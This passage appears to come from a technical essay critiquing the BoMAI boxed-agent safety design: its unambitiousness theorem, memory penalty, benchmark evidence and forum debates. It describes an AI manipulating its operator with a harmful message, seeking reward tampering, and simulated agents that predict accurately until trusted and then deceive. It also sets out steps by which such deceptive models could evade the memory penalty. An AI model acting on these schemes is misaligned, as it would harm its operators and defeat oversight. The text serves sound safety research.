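Theorem 5, called Eventual Benignity, states that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign world-models approaches 1. The proof combines three events:

- From some episode onwards, BoMAI's most probable model is ε-accurate. By Hutter's theorem and prior support, this has probability 1.
- Every ε-accurate model that is not benign uses more space than μ. By the Space Requirements Assumption, this also has probability 1 once ε is small enough.
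- From some episode onwards, BoMAI's most probable model uses no more space than μ. By Lemma 1, the probability of this approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

If all three events happen, then in any episode after both starting points, BoMAI's model is accurate and uses no more space than μ. An accurate model that was not benign would use more space than μ, so BoMAI's model must be benign. Since the first two events have probability 1, the chance that BoMAI ends up with benign models is at least the chance of the third, which is 99 per cent with the numbers above.

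An agent that plans with a benign model has no reason to shape the outside world, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that BoMAI is "probably asymptotically unambitious".

In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the commenter who thought the theorem would hold without any penalty also argued that many things besides the computer's memory could cause similar trouble. In the commenter's view, the theorem avoided them only because it was about the limit. Cohen replied that the real result was getting off-policy predictions right without ever testing them.

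The exchange concerned the 2019 design, but the later proof still relies partly on trial and error. The penalty favours a dangerous model that uses less memory than μ, and the Space Requirements Assumption implies only that such a model cannot be ε-accurate. BoMAI stops using it because the model's predictions about BoMAI's own behaviour turn out wrong, and some of that behaviour may have followed the model's advice. Cohen's description is right about accurate models like ν†, which BoMAI can reject without acting on them, but the commenter's objection still applies to dangerous models that are small and inaccurate.

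### One value of β for all models

The theorem depends on the order in which its quantities are fixed. The designers first choose an acceptable chance of failure, say 1 per cent, and then a single β that achieves it. BoMAI uses that β in every episode, and the episode after which all its models are benign depends on what happens as the agent runs.

A weaker claim would be that for each dangerous model there is some β that puts ν* ahead of it. That would allow an endless series of dangerous models, each larger than ν* by one cell, whose machines have two, four, eight, and so on times the weight of ν*'s machine. A small enough β would put ν* ahead of any one of them, but no single β would put it ahead of them all.

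Such a series cannot exist, because the weights of all machines add up to 1. If the machine for ν* has weight p, all the others together have at most 1/p times that weight. A β well below p therefore outweighs the advantage of all larger models combined, which is why the bound β/(p(1 − β)) depends only on β and p.

The remaining 1 per cent is a share of possible lifetimes, not of episodes. In 99 per cent of possible lifetimes, BoMAI eventually stops using dangerous models for good, and in the rest it may keep returning to them forever.

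### What the theorem leaves out

The number of episodes before all of BoMAI's models are benign is finite, but the proof gives no upper bound on it. An example adapted from Hutter shows why. Suppose the operator gives a reward of 1 for the first n timesteps and 0 from then on, and BoMAI's most probable model predicts 1 forever. The model is wrong from the start, but no observation reveals the error until timestep n + 1, and n can be arbitrarily large.

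For predictions only one timestep ahead, Hutter shows that the expected errors over the agent's whole life add up to at most 21/w(μ). With p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, β = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁷ and the 40 cells of ν*, this is about 21 × 2⁴¹²⁸⁰. For an agent that averages over all its models, the corresponding limit is the natural logarithm of 1/w(μ), or about 28,600. BoMAI doesn't get this much smaller limit because it has to plan with a single model. The theorem doesn't cover what BoMAI might do while it is still using inaccurate models.

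The theorem also does not rule out failure for any positive β. The designers cannot set β = 0, because that would remove every model that needs any memory during an episode, including the true one, so prior support would fail.

The theorem also doesn't rule out harmful side effects. A model in which reward is the number the operator enters counts as benign even if the best way to raise that number is to convince the operator of something false and dangerous. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai won a prize for objecting to the word "benign" on these grounds. He argued that an agent with an incentive to manipulate the operator could plant an idea that spread outside and did great damage, even without aiming to. Cohen agreed that nothing guarantees what happens to the operator.

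Cohen compared the concern to the fear that the first nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. He thought a generally intelligent agent would probably produce unprecedented states of mind in people, and that it is right to ask whether those could cause a catastrophe. Dai thought his own concern was more specific. The comparison seems to understate the problem, because BoMAI would choose its text for its effect on a human mind, and an idea that strongly affects one person may well affect others.

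Finally, the theorem assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues remark that all results in computer science assume this, but it matters more than usual for BoMAI because ν† is a hypothesis about tampering. The theorem implies that BoMAI eventually has no reason to cause tampering. An intruder or a careless technician could still change a stored reward, however. BoMAI would then learn from a record that the true environment did not produce, and Hutter's theorem would no longer apply.

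A severe penalty would offer some protection against this. Suppose ν† gives each altered reward a probability of one half and ν* gives it one in a million. Each alteration then favours ν† by about 19 bits. If ν† needs five more cells than ν*, β is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁷ and the rest of the prior is the same for both, ν† would overtake ν* after about 270 alterations. But if ν* gives an altered reward a probability of zero, a single alteration reduces its posterior weight to zero.

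## Testing the assumption about memory

Cohen and colleagues support the Space Requirements Assumption with an intuition and a small dataset. Neither settles whether every accurate but dangerous model needs more memory than the true environment's model.

### Why outside consequences should take memory

A model that distinguishes R states of the room needs log₂ R cells to record which one it is in. If it also tracks an outside world with Q possible states, it must distinguish R × Q combinations, which takes log₂ R + log₂ Q cells. A toy room with 1,024 states needs 10 cells, and an outside world with 2²⁰ states (about a million) needs another 20. The model cannot save the room's 10 cells by leaving out the room, because the operator's replies come from the room.

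Cohen and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they claim that, among sufficiently accurate models, modelling the room and the outside takes more space than modelling the room alone. But a model that tracks only one yes-or-no fact about the outside needs just one extra cell, however large the outside is. The assumption still holds as long as some difference in space remains.

### The data from OpenAI Gym

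Cohen and colleagues tested the broader claim that modelling a larger environment requires more memory. They used OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for reinforcement-learning agents, and consulted its public leaderboard on 3 September 2019.

They considered agents that performed above the median in their environment and used a neural network, which passes numbers through successive layers of units. They used the number of units in the network's widest hidden layer, a layer between the input and the output, as a proxy for the agent's memory. For each environment, they kept the agent for which this number was smallest. They used the environment's state dimension, the number of values that describe its state, as a proxy for its size. They excluded environments where the agent sees raw pixels, because the proxy fails there. Several others had no suitable agent, which left ten environments.

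| Environment | Task | State dimension | Width of widest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | Drive a weak car up a hill | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | Swing a pendulum upright | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | Swing up a two-part arm | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | Land a spacecraft | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | The same, with adjustable thrust | 8 | 128 |
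| Walker2d | Walk on two legs | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | Walk on four legs | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | Walk over gentle ground | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | Walk over obstacles | 24 | 1,600 |

Spearman's rank correlation, which ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, is about 0.90 for these two columns. Of the 42 pairs of environments with different listed dimensions, the environment with the larger dimension has the wider network in 36, an equally wide one in three and a narrower one in three. The 2021 journal version repeats the ten rows from the conference paper's appendix and adds no later data.

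Two of the listed dimensions look too low. Walker2d's robot has six joints, whose angles and speeds make 12 numbers, and the height, tilt and motion of its body bring the total to 17. Ant's robot has eight joints, which give 16 numbers, and its body brings the total to at least 27. Replacing the two 11s with 17 and 27 lowers the correlation to about 0.85. A higher figure for Ant would not change the correlation, because 27 is already the largest of the ten.

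### What the widths measure

The correlation is high, but it concerns a different kind of program from a world-model, which has to predict the next observation. The links in the table lead to agents trained with methods such as deep Q-learning and soft actor-critic, which learn what to do without having to make that prediction. A person can keep an umbrella up in a storm without forecasting the gusts, and an agent can likewise act well in an environment it could not predict.

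Width is also a loose proxy for memory. The environment gives the agent its current state at every timestep, so a simple network can compute an action and discard its intermediate results before the next timestep. BoMAI's world-models, by contrast, have to carry the state of the room in their ℓ cells from one timestep to the next. Width therefore reflects how much the network calculates at once more than how much it remembers.

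For example, the selected network is twice as wide for the continuous version of LunarLander, where the agent chooses from a range of thrusts, as for the original. The size of the environment doesn't explain the difference, because both versions have the same state and nearly the same physics.

The smallest width submitted may also be far above the smallest that would work. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), the white paper on the collection, notes that arbitrary amounts of computation can raise an agent's final performance, so entrants had little reason to keep their networks small. In a later copy of OpenAI's *Leaderboard*, a wiki that anyone can edit, one user reports solving both MountainCarContinuous and version 3 of BipedalWalker with a preset formula and no training. A formula has no hidden layers, so 400 is unlikely to be the minimum width needed for walking.

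Environments with few entries may appear to need more memory than they do, because fewer entries make it less likely that one of them is small. That copy lists 22 entries for LunarLander but only four for Ant. "Above the median" also means different things in different rows, because the wiki ranks some environments by final score and others by how few episodes the agent needed to solve them.

Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and offer it mainly to show that people can test the assumption empirically. It does show that, but it only weakly supports the assumption itself, because a tendency across ten environments cannot establish a claim about every dangerous model.

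### A test with nested environments

Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether a model needs more memory for an environment whose state space is a strict superset of another's. They had not found any data on this.

The closest pair in their table is BipedalWalker and its Hardcore version, where the same robot also faces obstacles. The width rises from 400 to 1,600, as the assumption would suggest. But different people trained the two agents with different algorithms, and the obstacles affect the robot while it walks, whereas outside events cannot affect BoMAI's room during an episode.

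Cohen and colleagues say their assumption requires only a result about nested environments, but it seems to require more. A model that has to predict every variable of the larger environment will need more memory. A dangerous model of BoMAI's situation, however, has to predict only the same observations and rewards as a harmless one, and it differs in what it predicts for actions that BoMAI doesn't take.

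A more direct test could work as follows:

1. Build a small simulated room where an operator enters rewards, and an outside process that can alter the stored rewards after the episode.
2. Generate one set of episodes where the reward to predict is the number the operator entered, and another where it is the number stored after the outside process has run. Include episodes with tampering in both.
3. Train predictors that can carry only a limited amount of information from one timestep to the next, and find the smallest limit that achieves a chosen accuracy on each set.
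4. Repeat the comparison with larger outside processes.

The assumption would gain support if the second set always needed more memory. If the extra memory stopped growing as the outside process grew, the predictors would be using a short summary of that process. Training could still fail to produce a dangerous model that exists, so the test could refute the assumption more easily than confirm it.

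### A short rule in place of the outside world

Cohen and colleagues do not examine possible counterexamples. One possibility is a model that simulates many possible futures between episodes, reduces them to a rule such as "if the operator leaves intending to alter the computer, the last reward is 1", and copies the rule onto its bounded tape. The model already simulates the operator, so it only needs a few extra cells to specify which intention to look for.

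The rule doesn't have to be accurate. As long as no operator leaves with that intention, the model makes the same predictions as the operator model ν*, and no evidence tests the rule. The intuition about memory is strongest for models that simulate the outside world faithfully, but a dangerous model can represent everything outside the room crudely. Acting on such a model, BoMAI would try to produce the intention in the operator, and only that attempt would test the rule.

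The assumption still holds if the rule takes 100 cells, because at β = 0.01 the space penalty then lowers the model's prior by a factor of 10²⁰⁰. The assumption may fail if the model can store the rule somewhere the penalty does not count.

The conference version's definition of space counts only the cells on the bounded tape, so it leaves out information stored in the machine's states. We can rewrite any machine to use none of these cells by giving it a separate state for every combination of its old state, the tape's contents and the position of the head. A machine with 1,000 states and 40 cells becomes one with 1,000 × 2⁴⁰ × 40 states, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁶. Both ν* and the memory model ν† can be rewritten this way, so ν† does not need more space than the true environment, and the assumption fails under that definition.

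The journal version's extra term, log₂ S, fixes this. With it, the original machine counts as using about 50 cells of space and the rewritten one about 55, so the rewriting doesn't reduce the measured space. But a rule that adds 1,000 states to a machine with a million still adds only about 0.0014 of a cell.

In that case, most of the protection comes from dividing the prior by N_S, the number of machines of the same size. If N_S grows a thousandfold with each extra state, as in the earlier example, 1,000 extra states lower the prior by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰, whatever the value of β. This helps BoMAI in practice, but the Space Requirements Assumption refers only to space.

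### A rival that is smaller than the truth

The assumption compares dangerous models with μ, a model that is exactly right about every sequence of actions. A dangerous model only has to be accurate about what happens under BoMAI's actual policy, including any episodes the mentor still controls, so it can save memory by being less accurate about everything else.

The limit ℓ has to cover the most demanding sequence of actions. Suppose ordinary episodes need 900,000 cells, but a long chain of riddles would make the operator's thoughts so complicated that μ needs 1,000,000. A rival model could represent ordinary episodes exactly, predict a reward of zero for the riddles and use another 50,000 cells to model outside consequences. If neither BoMAI nor the mentor ever sets the riddles, this rival model is perfectly accurate on-policy and uses 50,000 fewer cells than μ, so the assumption fails.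 Because the model predicts zero reward for the riddles, it also gives BoMAI no reason to try them and discover the error.

The strict standard of accuracy does not prevent this, because it places no limit on errors about what BoMAI never does.

At β = 0.01, the penalty now favours the dangerous rival over μ by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. BoMAI might still be safe, because a harmless model that ignores both the riddles and the outside world could use only 900,000 cells, and the penalty would favour it over the dangerous one by the same factor. But its zero rewards for the riddles do not match anything recognisable in the real world. If only recognisable features count, this harmless model is not benign either, so it also violates the assumption.

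A more plausible assumption is that for every accurate dangerous model, there is an equally accurate harmless one that needs less space. A model would have to count as harmless even if it makes errors about actions that BoMAI never takes. The existing proof would not work with this assumption, because it compares every larger model with μ, which is right under any policy. The small harmless model is right only under some policies, and changing β can change the policy. Cohen and colleagues invite formal work of this kind when they suggest that their assumption might follow from other reasonable ones.

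### Using the same cells twice

The memory for the outside adds to the memory for the room only if the model needs both at once. Suppose a model uses 700,000 cells to keep track of the room and another 300,000 to work out the operator's next reply. Once it has the reply, those 300,000 cells are free until the next action. It could use them to work out what would happen outside and still never need more than 1,000,000 cells.

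In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, David Krueger raised a similar difficulty for the older penalty on computing time when he commented on reusing a simulation of human thoughts. Reuse is easier under the current penalty because it does not count computing time. A model can erase an intermediate result and calculate it again later, however long that takes.

But a model can't reuse all of its space. The unbounded tape is locked during an episode, so a model that needs an up-to-date description of the outside world must keep it on the bounded tape throughout and can't erase it to make room for the operator's thoughts. A faithful model of the outside world therefore still takes up extra space for the facts it stores, even if its calculations require none.

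A crude model can also avoid this by generating an invented outside world from its own rules whenever it needs one. It then needs extra space only for the states that contain those rules. The counterexamples are most serious when one model combines them by using a short, untested rule, leaving out what BoMAI never does, and calculating in borrowed cells. They make the assumption doubtful as stated, but they do not show that BoMAI would choose such a model over a smaller, harmless one.

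### Memory penalties in neural networks

To use the idea in a trained system, designers would have to decide which parts of a neural network correspond to the parts of BoMAI's Turing machine. A recurrent network is the simplest case, because it carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from one timestep to the next.

| Turing machine | Closest part of a recurrent network |
|---|---|
| Bounded tape | The hidden state it carries through an episode |
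| Unbounded tape | Storage it can use only between episodes |
| Table of rules | The weights, which determine how it calculates |

BoMAI's most probable model is the one that minimises the following sum, apart from terms that depend on the number of states:

−log₂ P(history | ν) + Space(ν) × log₂(1/β).

The first term measures, in bits, how badly the model predicted the history, and training usually minimises something similar. The second term adds log₂(1/β) bits for each cell. For a network, designers could count the bits in its hidden state instead of cells.

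Suppose one network carries 100 numbers of 16 bits each and another carries 200. The larger network has 1,600 extra bits of memory. If its predictions are better by 0.1 bit per timestep, it needs 16,000 timesteps to make up for the penalty for that memory at β = 0.5. At β = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁷, the value from the earlier illustration, it needs about 16 million.

Training often minimises the average error per timestep instead of the total. A constant penalty added to that average would not lose influence as evidence accumulated, so it could permanently keep the network too small to be accurate. To match BoMAI, designers would have to divide the penalty by the number of timesteps observed so far.

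Cohen and colleagues did not train a network with a penalty like this. Developers routinely choose the size of a recurrent network's hidden state before training, but that only sets a maximum. If the maximum is larger than modeling the room requires, the network can use the spare capacity to model outside consequences without penalty. Developers could train networks of several sizes and use the formula above to compare them, or they could add noise to the hidden state during training and penalize the network for the information that gets through.

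A penalty on the hidden state alone would not cover the weights. A network with a billion 16-bit weights stores 16 billion bits in them, about 244,000 times the 65,536 bits in a hidden state of 4,096 such numbers. If training updates the weights between episodes, they can store current facts about the outside world, and the network can use those facts at every timestep. BoMAI's models cannot read the unbounded tape this way.

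Training could store a table of outside consequences in the weights, much like the table of predictions in Paul Christiano's objection to the 2019 draft.

Designers could try to copy the two tapes with two networks. A large network would run only between episodes and keep track of the outside world. It would pass a short list of numbers to a small network, which would predict the episode without access to the large one. A penalty on the hidden state and on that list would limit how much current information about the outside reached the small network. The designers would still need a separate penalty on the small network's weights, because the table of consequences could be stored in them instead.

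## Judging the agent before the limit

The safety theorem implies that BoMAI probably stops using dangerous world-models after some episode. It allows any finite number of dangerous episodes before that, and even one of these could do irreversible harm.

### What the theorem allows

Suppose BoMAI plans with dangerous models in 1,000 episodes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of irreversible harm outside the room. The chance that none of them causes such harm is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 10,000 such episodes it is below 0.01 per cent, and the theorem holds in both cases.

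The guarantee would hold even after a catastrophe, because the proof assumes only that something responds to BoMAI's actions forever. If an outside agent seized power in episode 5, kept the room running and supplied the rewards itself, its behaviour would be part of the true environment, and BoMAI could still end up with benign models.

In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Wei Dai asked how long BoMAI would take to become safe, but did not get a figure. Paul Christiano remarked that arguments about the limit assume people can run enough episodes without anything bad happening first. Cohen did not think the paper mentioned this. Dai wanted either a guarantee that covers every episode or a bound on the total harm. Cohen suspects that BoMAI is unambitious for its whole lifetime, but he put "asymptotically" in the title because he proved only that it becomes unambitious in the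 limit.

With a small enough β, the memory penalty limits the danger mostly to models that are no larger than the true environment's model, μ, and make wrong predictions at some point. Cohen said of a similar period in the 2019 design that BoMAI "has to be confused to be dangerous", like a self-driving car. He could not think of a plausible dangerous model for that period, but he put little weight on this because he had taken months to notice the memory model, ν†.

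A confused agent sounds clumsy, but a model can be right for thousands of episodes and wrong only once.

### What BoMAI learns from an open door

Cohen and colleagues give an argument, which they admit is "hand-waving", for expecting good behaviour early on. BoMAI will quickly learn from experience that it gets no more reward for an episode once somebody opens the door, and the mentor can drill this lesson. They expect BoMAI to learn it long before it knows enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans there.

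The lesson does protect against some plans, such as the earlier one that sent the operator out after the fourth timestep. BoMAI would reject that plan as soon as it learned about the zeros.

It would not reject a message at the last timestep, since the operator then leaves on time and BoMAI loses nothing. The drill also does not distinguish ν† from the operator model, ν*. When the operator leaves early, the computer gives BoMAI zeros and stores them, so both models predict zeros, and even a hundred thousand drills would leave their relative probabilities unchanged. To lose interest in tampering, BoMAI has to believe that nobody can change a reward after the computer has recorded it, and opening the door early does not test that belief.

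The agent might also learn about the outside world early. An operator who wants help with cancer research will type in a great deal about the world. The memory penalty does not delay this knowledge, because a model can store any amount of it on the unbounded tape. And a harmful plan might need only a persuasive message, with no detailed picture of what happens afterwards.

### Agents inside a hypothesis

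Dai and Christiano described a model that could behave perfectly until it had BoMAI's trust. Dai's comment on it won $120, the largest prize in the discussion, and Christiano won $35 for a related one. The danger would arise as follows:

1. BoMAI's hypotheses include short programs that simulate a simple artificial world. One example is a randomised version of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.
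2. Over a long enough run, such a world might produce intelligent inhabitants. They discover that part of their world serves as the program's output, and that an agent in some other world may be using it to make predictions.
3. The inhabitants want influence over that other world, so they try to predict what BoMAI's operator will do. They cannot see the real observations, but they can assume that their earlier outputs were correct, because their choices matter only if that is true.
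4. Accurate predictions raise the program's posterior probability until it becomes BoMAI's most probable model.
5. The inhabitants then output a high reward for a message that would manipulate the operator, and low rewards for everything else. BoMAI sends the message.

If the predicted reward does not arrive, the program loses probability. Christiano pointed out that this can happen only finitely many times. But by then the operator may have left the room with the message in mind.

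Such a program could be much shorter than one that predicts a person directly, even though it seems absurdly roundabout. Dai compared this to programming a robot, stranded on a planet without technology, to reach another star. The shortest program that would work is probably a general intelligence with a reason to go there, because a list of solutions to every problem along the way would be far longer.

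Christiano made the same point by counting bits. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to write down, and a fast, accurate approximation of the operator takes 1,000,000. A program that simulates scientists might take 1,500 bits, and the scientists could work out the approximation themselves. Under a prior that halves a program's weight for each extra bit, this program starts with 2⁹⁹⁸⁵⁰⁰ times the weight of the direct approximation. Evidence cannot reduce this ratio as long as both programs make the same predictions.

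A commenter called cousin_it won $20 for raising another concern about hypotheses with inhabitants. BoMAI might simulate beings who suffer, even in models it never uses for planning. Cohen replied that nothing in the design prevents this and that somebody would have to add a safeguard.

### Whether the simulated agents cost too much

Cohen first answered that the scientists waste computation. Suppose they have found an algorithm A that predicts the operator well. A program that simulates them also has to run A and, at some point, switch to deception. A program that only runs A is faster, so a penalty on computation time favours it.

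Dai replied that the program containing the scientists could still be shorter. Cohen thought an efficient approximation of physics would probably have a concise mathematical description of its own, in which case nobody would need scientists to find it. Dai doubted that such an approximation exists for quantum physics in general, although there may be tricks for approximating a human mind.

They also disagreed about how much the simulation would slow the program down. Cohen was 75 per cent confident that evolving life inside a program would slow it down egregiously, and 97 per cent confident that running an algorithm inside a simulated world would at least double its running time. Christiano answered that a program could hand control to the simulated agents and let them write code that runs at full speed. Dai pointed out that this depends on the machine. The programming language C, for example,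 has no basic command that runs a string of text as fast as an ordinary C program. BoMAI's models have the same limitation, because each is a Turing machine with a fixed table of rules that the simulated agents cannot extend.

Dai then suggested that the most successful of these machines would already have the important routines in their rules. Christiano added that building in the innermost part of one loop would save nearly all of the running time. Cohen answered that each built-in routine makes the description longer. Once everything is built in, the program consists of accurate prediction plus a later betrayal, and its description is longer than that of accurate prediction alone.

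This last reply treats the betrayal as an extra instruction. In Dai's and Christiano's account, the betrayal needs no extra instruction because it follows from the same goals that made the scientists predict accurately. Christiano asked for a concrete search method that would find good approximations and beat every program of this kind on speed or length. Cohen had none in mind, though he noted that many powerful algorithms are short. His reply would work if a short, harmless method of doing science exists, but neither side showed whether one does.

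In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) return to the dispute and reject six arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including one that Christiano made in 2016 about simulated agents. They note that in most of these arguments the danger comes from a subroutine inside the learner. Their conclusion does not carry over directly to BoMAI, because an imitator takes an action about as often as it expects a person to, whereas BoMAI looks for the action with the highest predicted reward. One false prediction about an untried message can therefore determine what BoMAI does.

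### Christiano's precomputed table

Cohen's argument about wasted computation also required a prior that actually penalized it. Christiano's example of the precomputed table showed that the prior in the early 2019 draft did not. At β = 0.999, the honest simulation of the room was penalized by about 1.44 trillion bits. The table avoided nearly all of this penalty and needed only a few extra bits to specify how many episodes it covered. A few dozen bits can specify 10¹⁰⁰ episodes, and very few more can specify 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰.

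For all those episodes, the penalty on slow models would not affect the ranking, so simulated scientists could think for as long as they liked while a program prepared the table. Christiano thought the scientists would probably dominate the prior during this period. Cohen put the chance at one in five, called that very high for practical purposes, and conceded the point.

He then proposed penalizing the running time of the program that prepares the table, at one twentieth of the rate for a model's steps in an episode. Precomputing 20 episodes would then add as much penalty as the honest simulation receives in total, so a longer table would have no advantage. The May 2019 version counted the machine's states instead.

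The 2020 conference version penalises memory but doesn't specify how the prior depends on the machine, so the flaw could return. Suppose an honest model needs a trillion cells and β is 0.5, which gives it a penalty of a trillion bits. A machine that stores the answers in its table of rules needs few cells. If the designers weighted machines by the length of the shortest program that prints them, that machine would again outweigh the honest model. The journal version prevents this by dividing each machine's prior by the number of machines with the same number of states. If that number grows a thousandfold with each state, adding a million states to the table adds a penalty of about 10 million bits.

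### Why using one model may not help

BoMAI plans with only its most probable model, and Cohen thought this made a takeover by simulated agents much harder. He guessed that in an agent that averages over its models, programs with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total probability could cooperate to take control. In BoMAI, a program must be the most probable one to have any influence, and cooperating with other programs doesn't help it.

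Christiano answered that picking the most probable model is much like drawing one at random from the prior, since some model will happen to have a slightly shorter description than the others. If the draw is fair and simulated agents make up 60 per cent of the prior, one of them is picked about 60 per cent of the time. Using only the most probable model therefore protects BoMAI if simulated agents are rare in the prior, but not if they dominate it.

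### What survives under the memory penalty

Much of this exchange concerned computing time, which the current prior does not penalise, so part of Dai's argument loses its force. Simulating quantum physics takes so many steps that a time penalty would have to be very mild for BoMAI ever to adopt an accurate model. The scientists' extra steps would then hardly matter. But a computer can simulate a quantum system by adding up its possible histories one at a time, reusing the same memory cells. This is extremely slow but needs only a moderate amount of memory, so an accurate model no longer depends on a mild penalty.

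Cohen's main defence fares worse. The scientists' extra steps are now free, and so is the memory for their world if the program simulates it only between episodes:

1. Between episodes, the program runs the simulated world on the unbounded tape for as long as the scientists need.
2. The scientists design a compact predictor of the room, and the program copies it onto the bounded tape.
3. During the episode, their world stands still while the predictor runs.
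4. Before the episode in which they want to deceive BoMAI, they supply a different predictor, which gives a reward of 1 for the harmful message and 0 for anything else.

The deceptive predictor can be simpler than the accurate one, so its deception needs no additional memory cells. The penalty then applies only to the memory the program uses to predict the room, as it would for an accurate model.

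A smaller β does not solve this. At β = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁷, the value from the earlier illustration, the penalty on about 992 cells would offset the scientists' lead of 998,500 bits. A direct model would therefore overtake them if it used 992 fewer cells than their predictor, but they have a strong incentive to make that predictor as compact as possible. If the two use the same number of cells, β cancels out and the shorter program is favored.

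The Space Requirements Assumption does not exclude these programs either, because it covers only models that are accurate about BoMAI's entire future, and these programs will one day predict a false reward. BoMAI discards such a program only after that prediction fails.

The prediction might not even fail. Another commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* described a model that makes accurate predictions for every action the mentor might take and for one other action that the model selects. For all remaining actions, it predicts whatever rewards will make BoMAI choose the selected action. If that action earns at least as much as the mentor's best action, nothing BoMAI observes refutes the model.

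Cohen replied that if such a model chooses actions for their effects outside, it has to simulate those effects, which the 2019 assumption about wasted computation ruled out. If it chooses them for other reasons, it is benign. Under the memory penalty, the model could choose a plan between episodes and store only that plan on the bounded tape. If it also saved memory the way the earlier model that ignored the riddles did, it could be another counterexample to the Space Requirements Assumption. Whether it would also be BoMAI's most probable model is unknown.

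### Finding a safe and useful β

Dai asked whether any β makes BoMAI both safe and intelligent enough to be useful. At a tiny β, its best model during any realistic period might just copy random bits to the output. A larger β lets it adopt better models sooner, but may also allow the simulated scientists.

To illustrate this with the time penalty, the subject of the exchange, suppose the scientists' program is 998,500 bits shorter than a direct model of the operator but takes a billion more steps per episode. Suppose also that the direct model takes 10 billion more steps per episode than a crude one and predicts better by 1,000 bits per episode.

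| β | Cost of the scientists' extra steps | Higher prior | Episodes of evidence needed to pay for 10 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | about 144,000 bits | The scientists | about 1,400 |
| 0.999 | about 1.44 million bits | The direct model | about 14,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 billion bits | The direct model | 10 million |

In this example, any β below about 0.9993 puts the direct model ahead. But this threshold depends on how many extra steps the scientists need. If they needed only a million, β would have to be below about 0.5, and BoMAI would need 10 million episodes, or over 1,100 years at an hour each. If they needed none, no β would work. Nobody knows the true number of extra steps, and under the memory penalty it could be zero.

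Cohen suggested starting with a very small β and raising it, since a β that is too small makes BoMAI useless but not dangerous. Dai pointed out that people would still have to know when to stop raising it. They could not tell this from good performance, because the scientists predict well until they choose not to.

Dai also doubted that the size of β mattered much, since for any positive β the evidence eventually outweighs the penalty and BoMAI moves to ever more accurate models. Cohen replied that β only has to affect the choice between equally accurate models, where the penalty must outweigh the advantage of a dangerous model's shorter description. Christiano was more pessimistic. He saw good arguments against simulated agents only if the prior gave no weight to simplicity and depended only on running time. The penalty this required would also grow with the complexity of the physics.

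When Dai pressed him, Cohen sketched a way to speed up learning while keeping β fixed at a safe value. Once BoMAI has enough observations for human-level performance, the designers exclude every model that uses fewer than s steps per episode. They then multiply s by a constant slightly above 1 after each episode until BoMAI performs at human level. Cohen assumed that a dangerous model takes longer than its harmless counterpart by at least some fixed factor.

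Setting a minimum number of steps could exclude the wrong model. If a harmless model takes 1,000 steps and its dangerous counterpart takes 2,000, a minimum of 1,500 excludes only the harmless one. Safety then depends on whether another harmless model that takes at least 1,500 steps outranks the dangerous one. Cohen said he needed to think more carefully about what would happen.

He also had an argument, which he called "shady", for why BoMAI might be safe and useful long before it finds the true environment. He took the best model available within a limited computing budget and treated its probabilities as the true ones. The theorems should then apply to this model in place of μ, and much sooner. Once the budget exceeded that of a human brain, BoMAI should be intelligent enough for practical purposes.

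But the proof about larger models needs μ to be exactly right. Suppose the true probability of a reward of 1 is 0.7, the best affordable model puts it at 0.6 and a worse rival at 0.9. Each reward multiplies the rival's probability relative to the affordable model by an expected factor of

0.7 × 0.9/0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1/0.4 = 1.125.

The expected factor would be 1 if the comparison included the true model. Without it, the rival still tends to lose in the long run, but the proof's upper limit on the rival's chance of ever getting far ahead no longer applies.

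### What the limit achieves by itself

Christiano argued that the theorem would hold without any device against ν†, because a model loses probability when it predicts wrongly. He allowed for one exception, in which a bad model discourages BoMAI from trying an action by predicting a low reward for it. That prediction would then go untested unless the mentor tried the action.

Christiano's broader complaint was that Cohen wanted something stronger than he had proved, and that the memory penalty might not deliver it. Cohen answered that the penalty gets untested predictions right without unsafe trials. This is convincing for ν†, but Christiano is right about the simulated scientists. If they predict accurately, use no extra cells and then make one false prediction, BoMAI rejects them only because of that prediction. The theorem covers them by trial and error, with or without the penalty.

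Christiano also warned that if an algorithm becomes safe only because it eventually uses far too much computation to be competitive, its behaviour in the limit is a poor guide to its earlier behaviour. Cohen agreed with the principle but did not think BoMAI's safety came from excessive computation.

### Guarantees that cover a whole lifetime

In a 2019 forum post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen considered what a stronger theorem could guarantee. He imagined an agent that correctly learns what people value from its observations. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince even this agent that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, so they have a tiny chance of writing that sequence. No such agent can therefore be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. It could still be safe in the limit, because the long-run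 share of flipped bits is small enough for a competent learner to handle.

Cohen accepts the risk from cosmic rays and mentions them only to ask what designers should aim for. His argument rules out absolute certainty, but not a lifetime guarantee with a probability of, say, 99.99 per cent. One commenter proposed a "probably approximately correct" bound, under which the agent comes within a stated margin of the best policy by a stated time, with at least a stated probability. The commenter doubted that anyone could prove such a bound for environments as general as BoMAI's.

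Another participant already had a result for a narrower case, called delegative reinforcement learning. At each step the agent either acts or lets an advisor act, and it acts only when it is confident enough that the advisor might have taken the same action. Assuming that the advisor never makes an irreversible mistake and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action, the proof gives a bound on the agent's regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of the best possible. This agent calls its advisor when it is unsure that an action is safe, whereas BoMAI calls its mentor when it expects to learn something.

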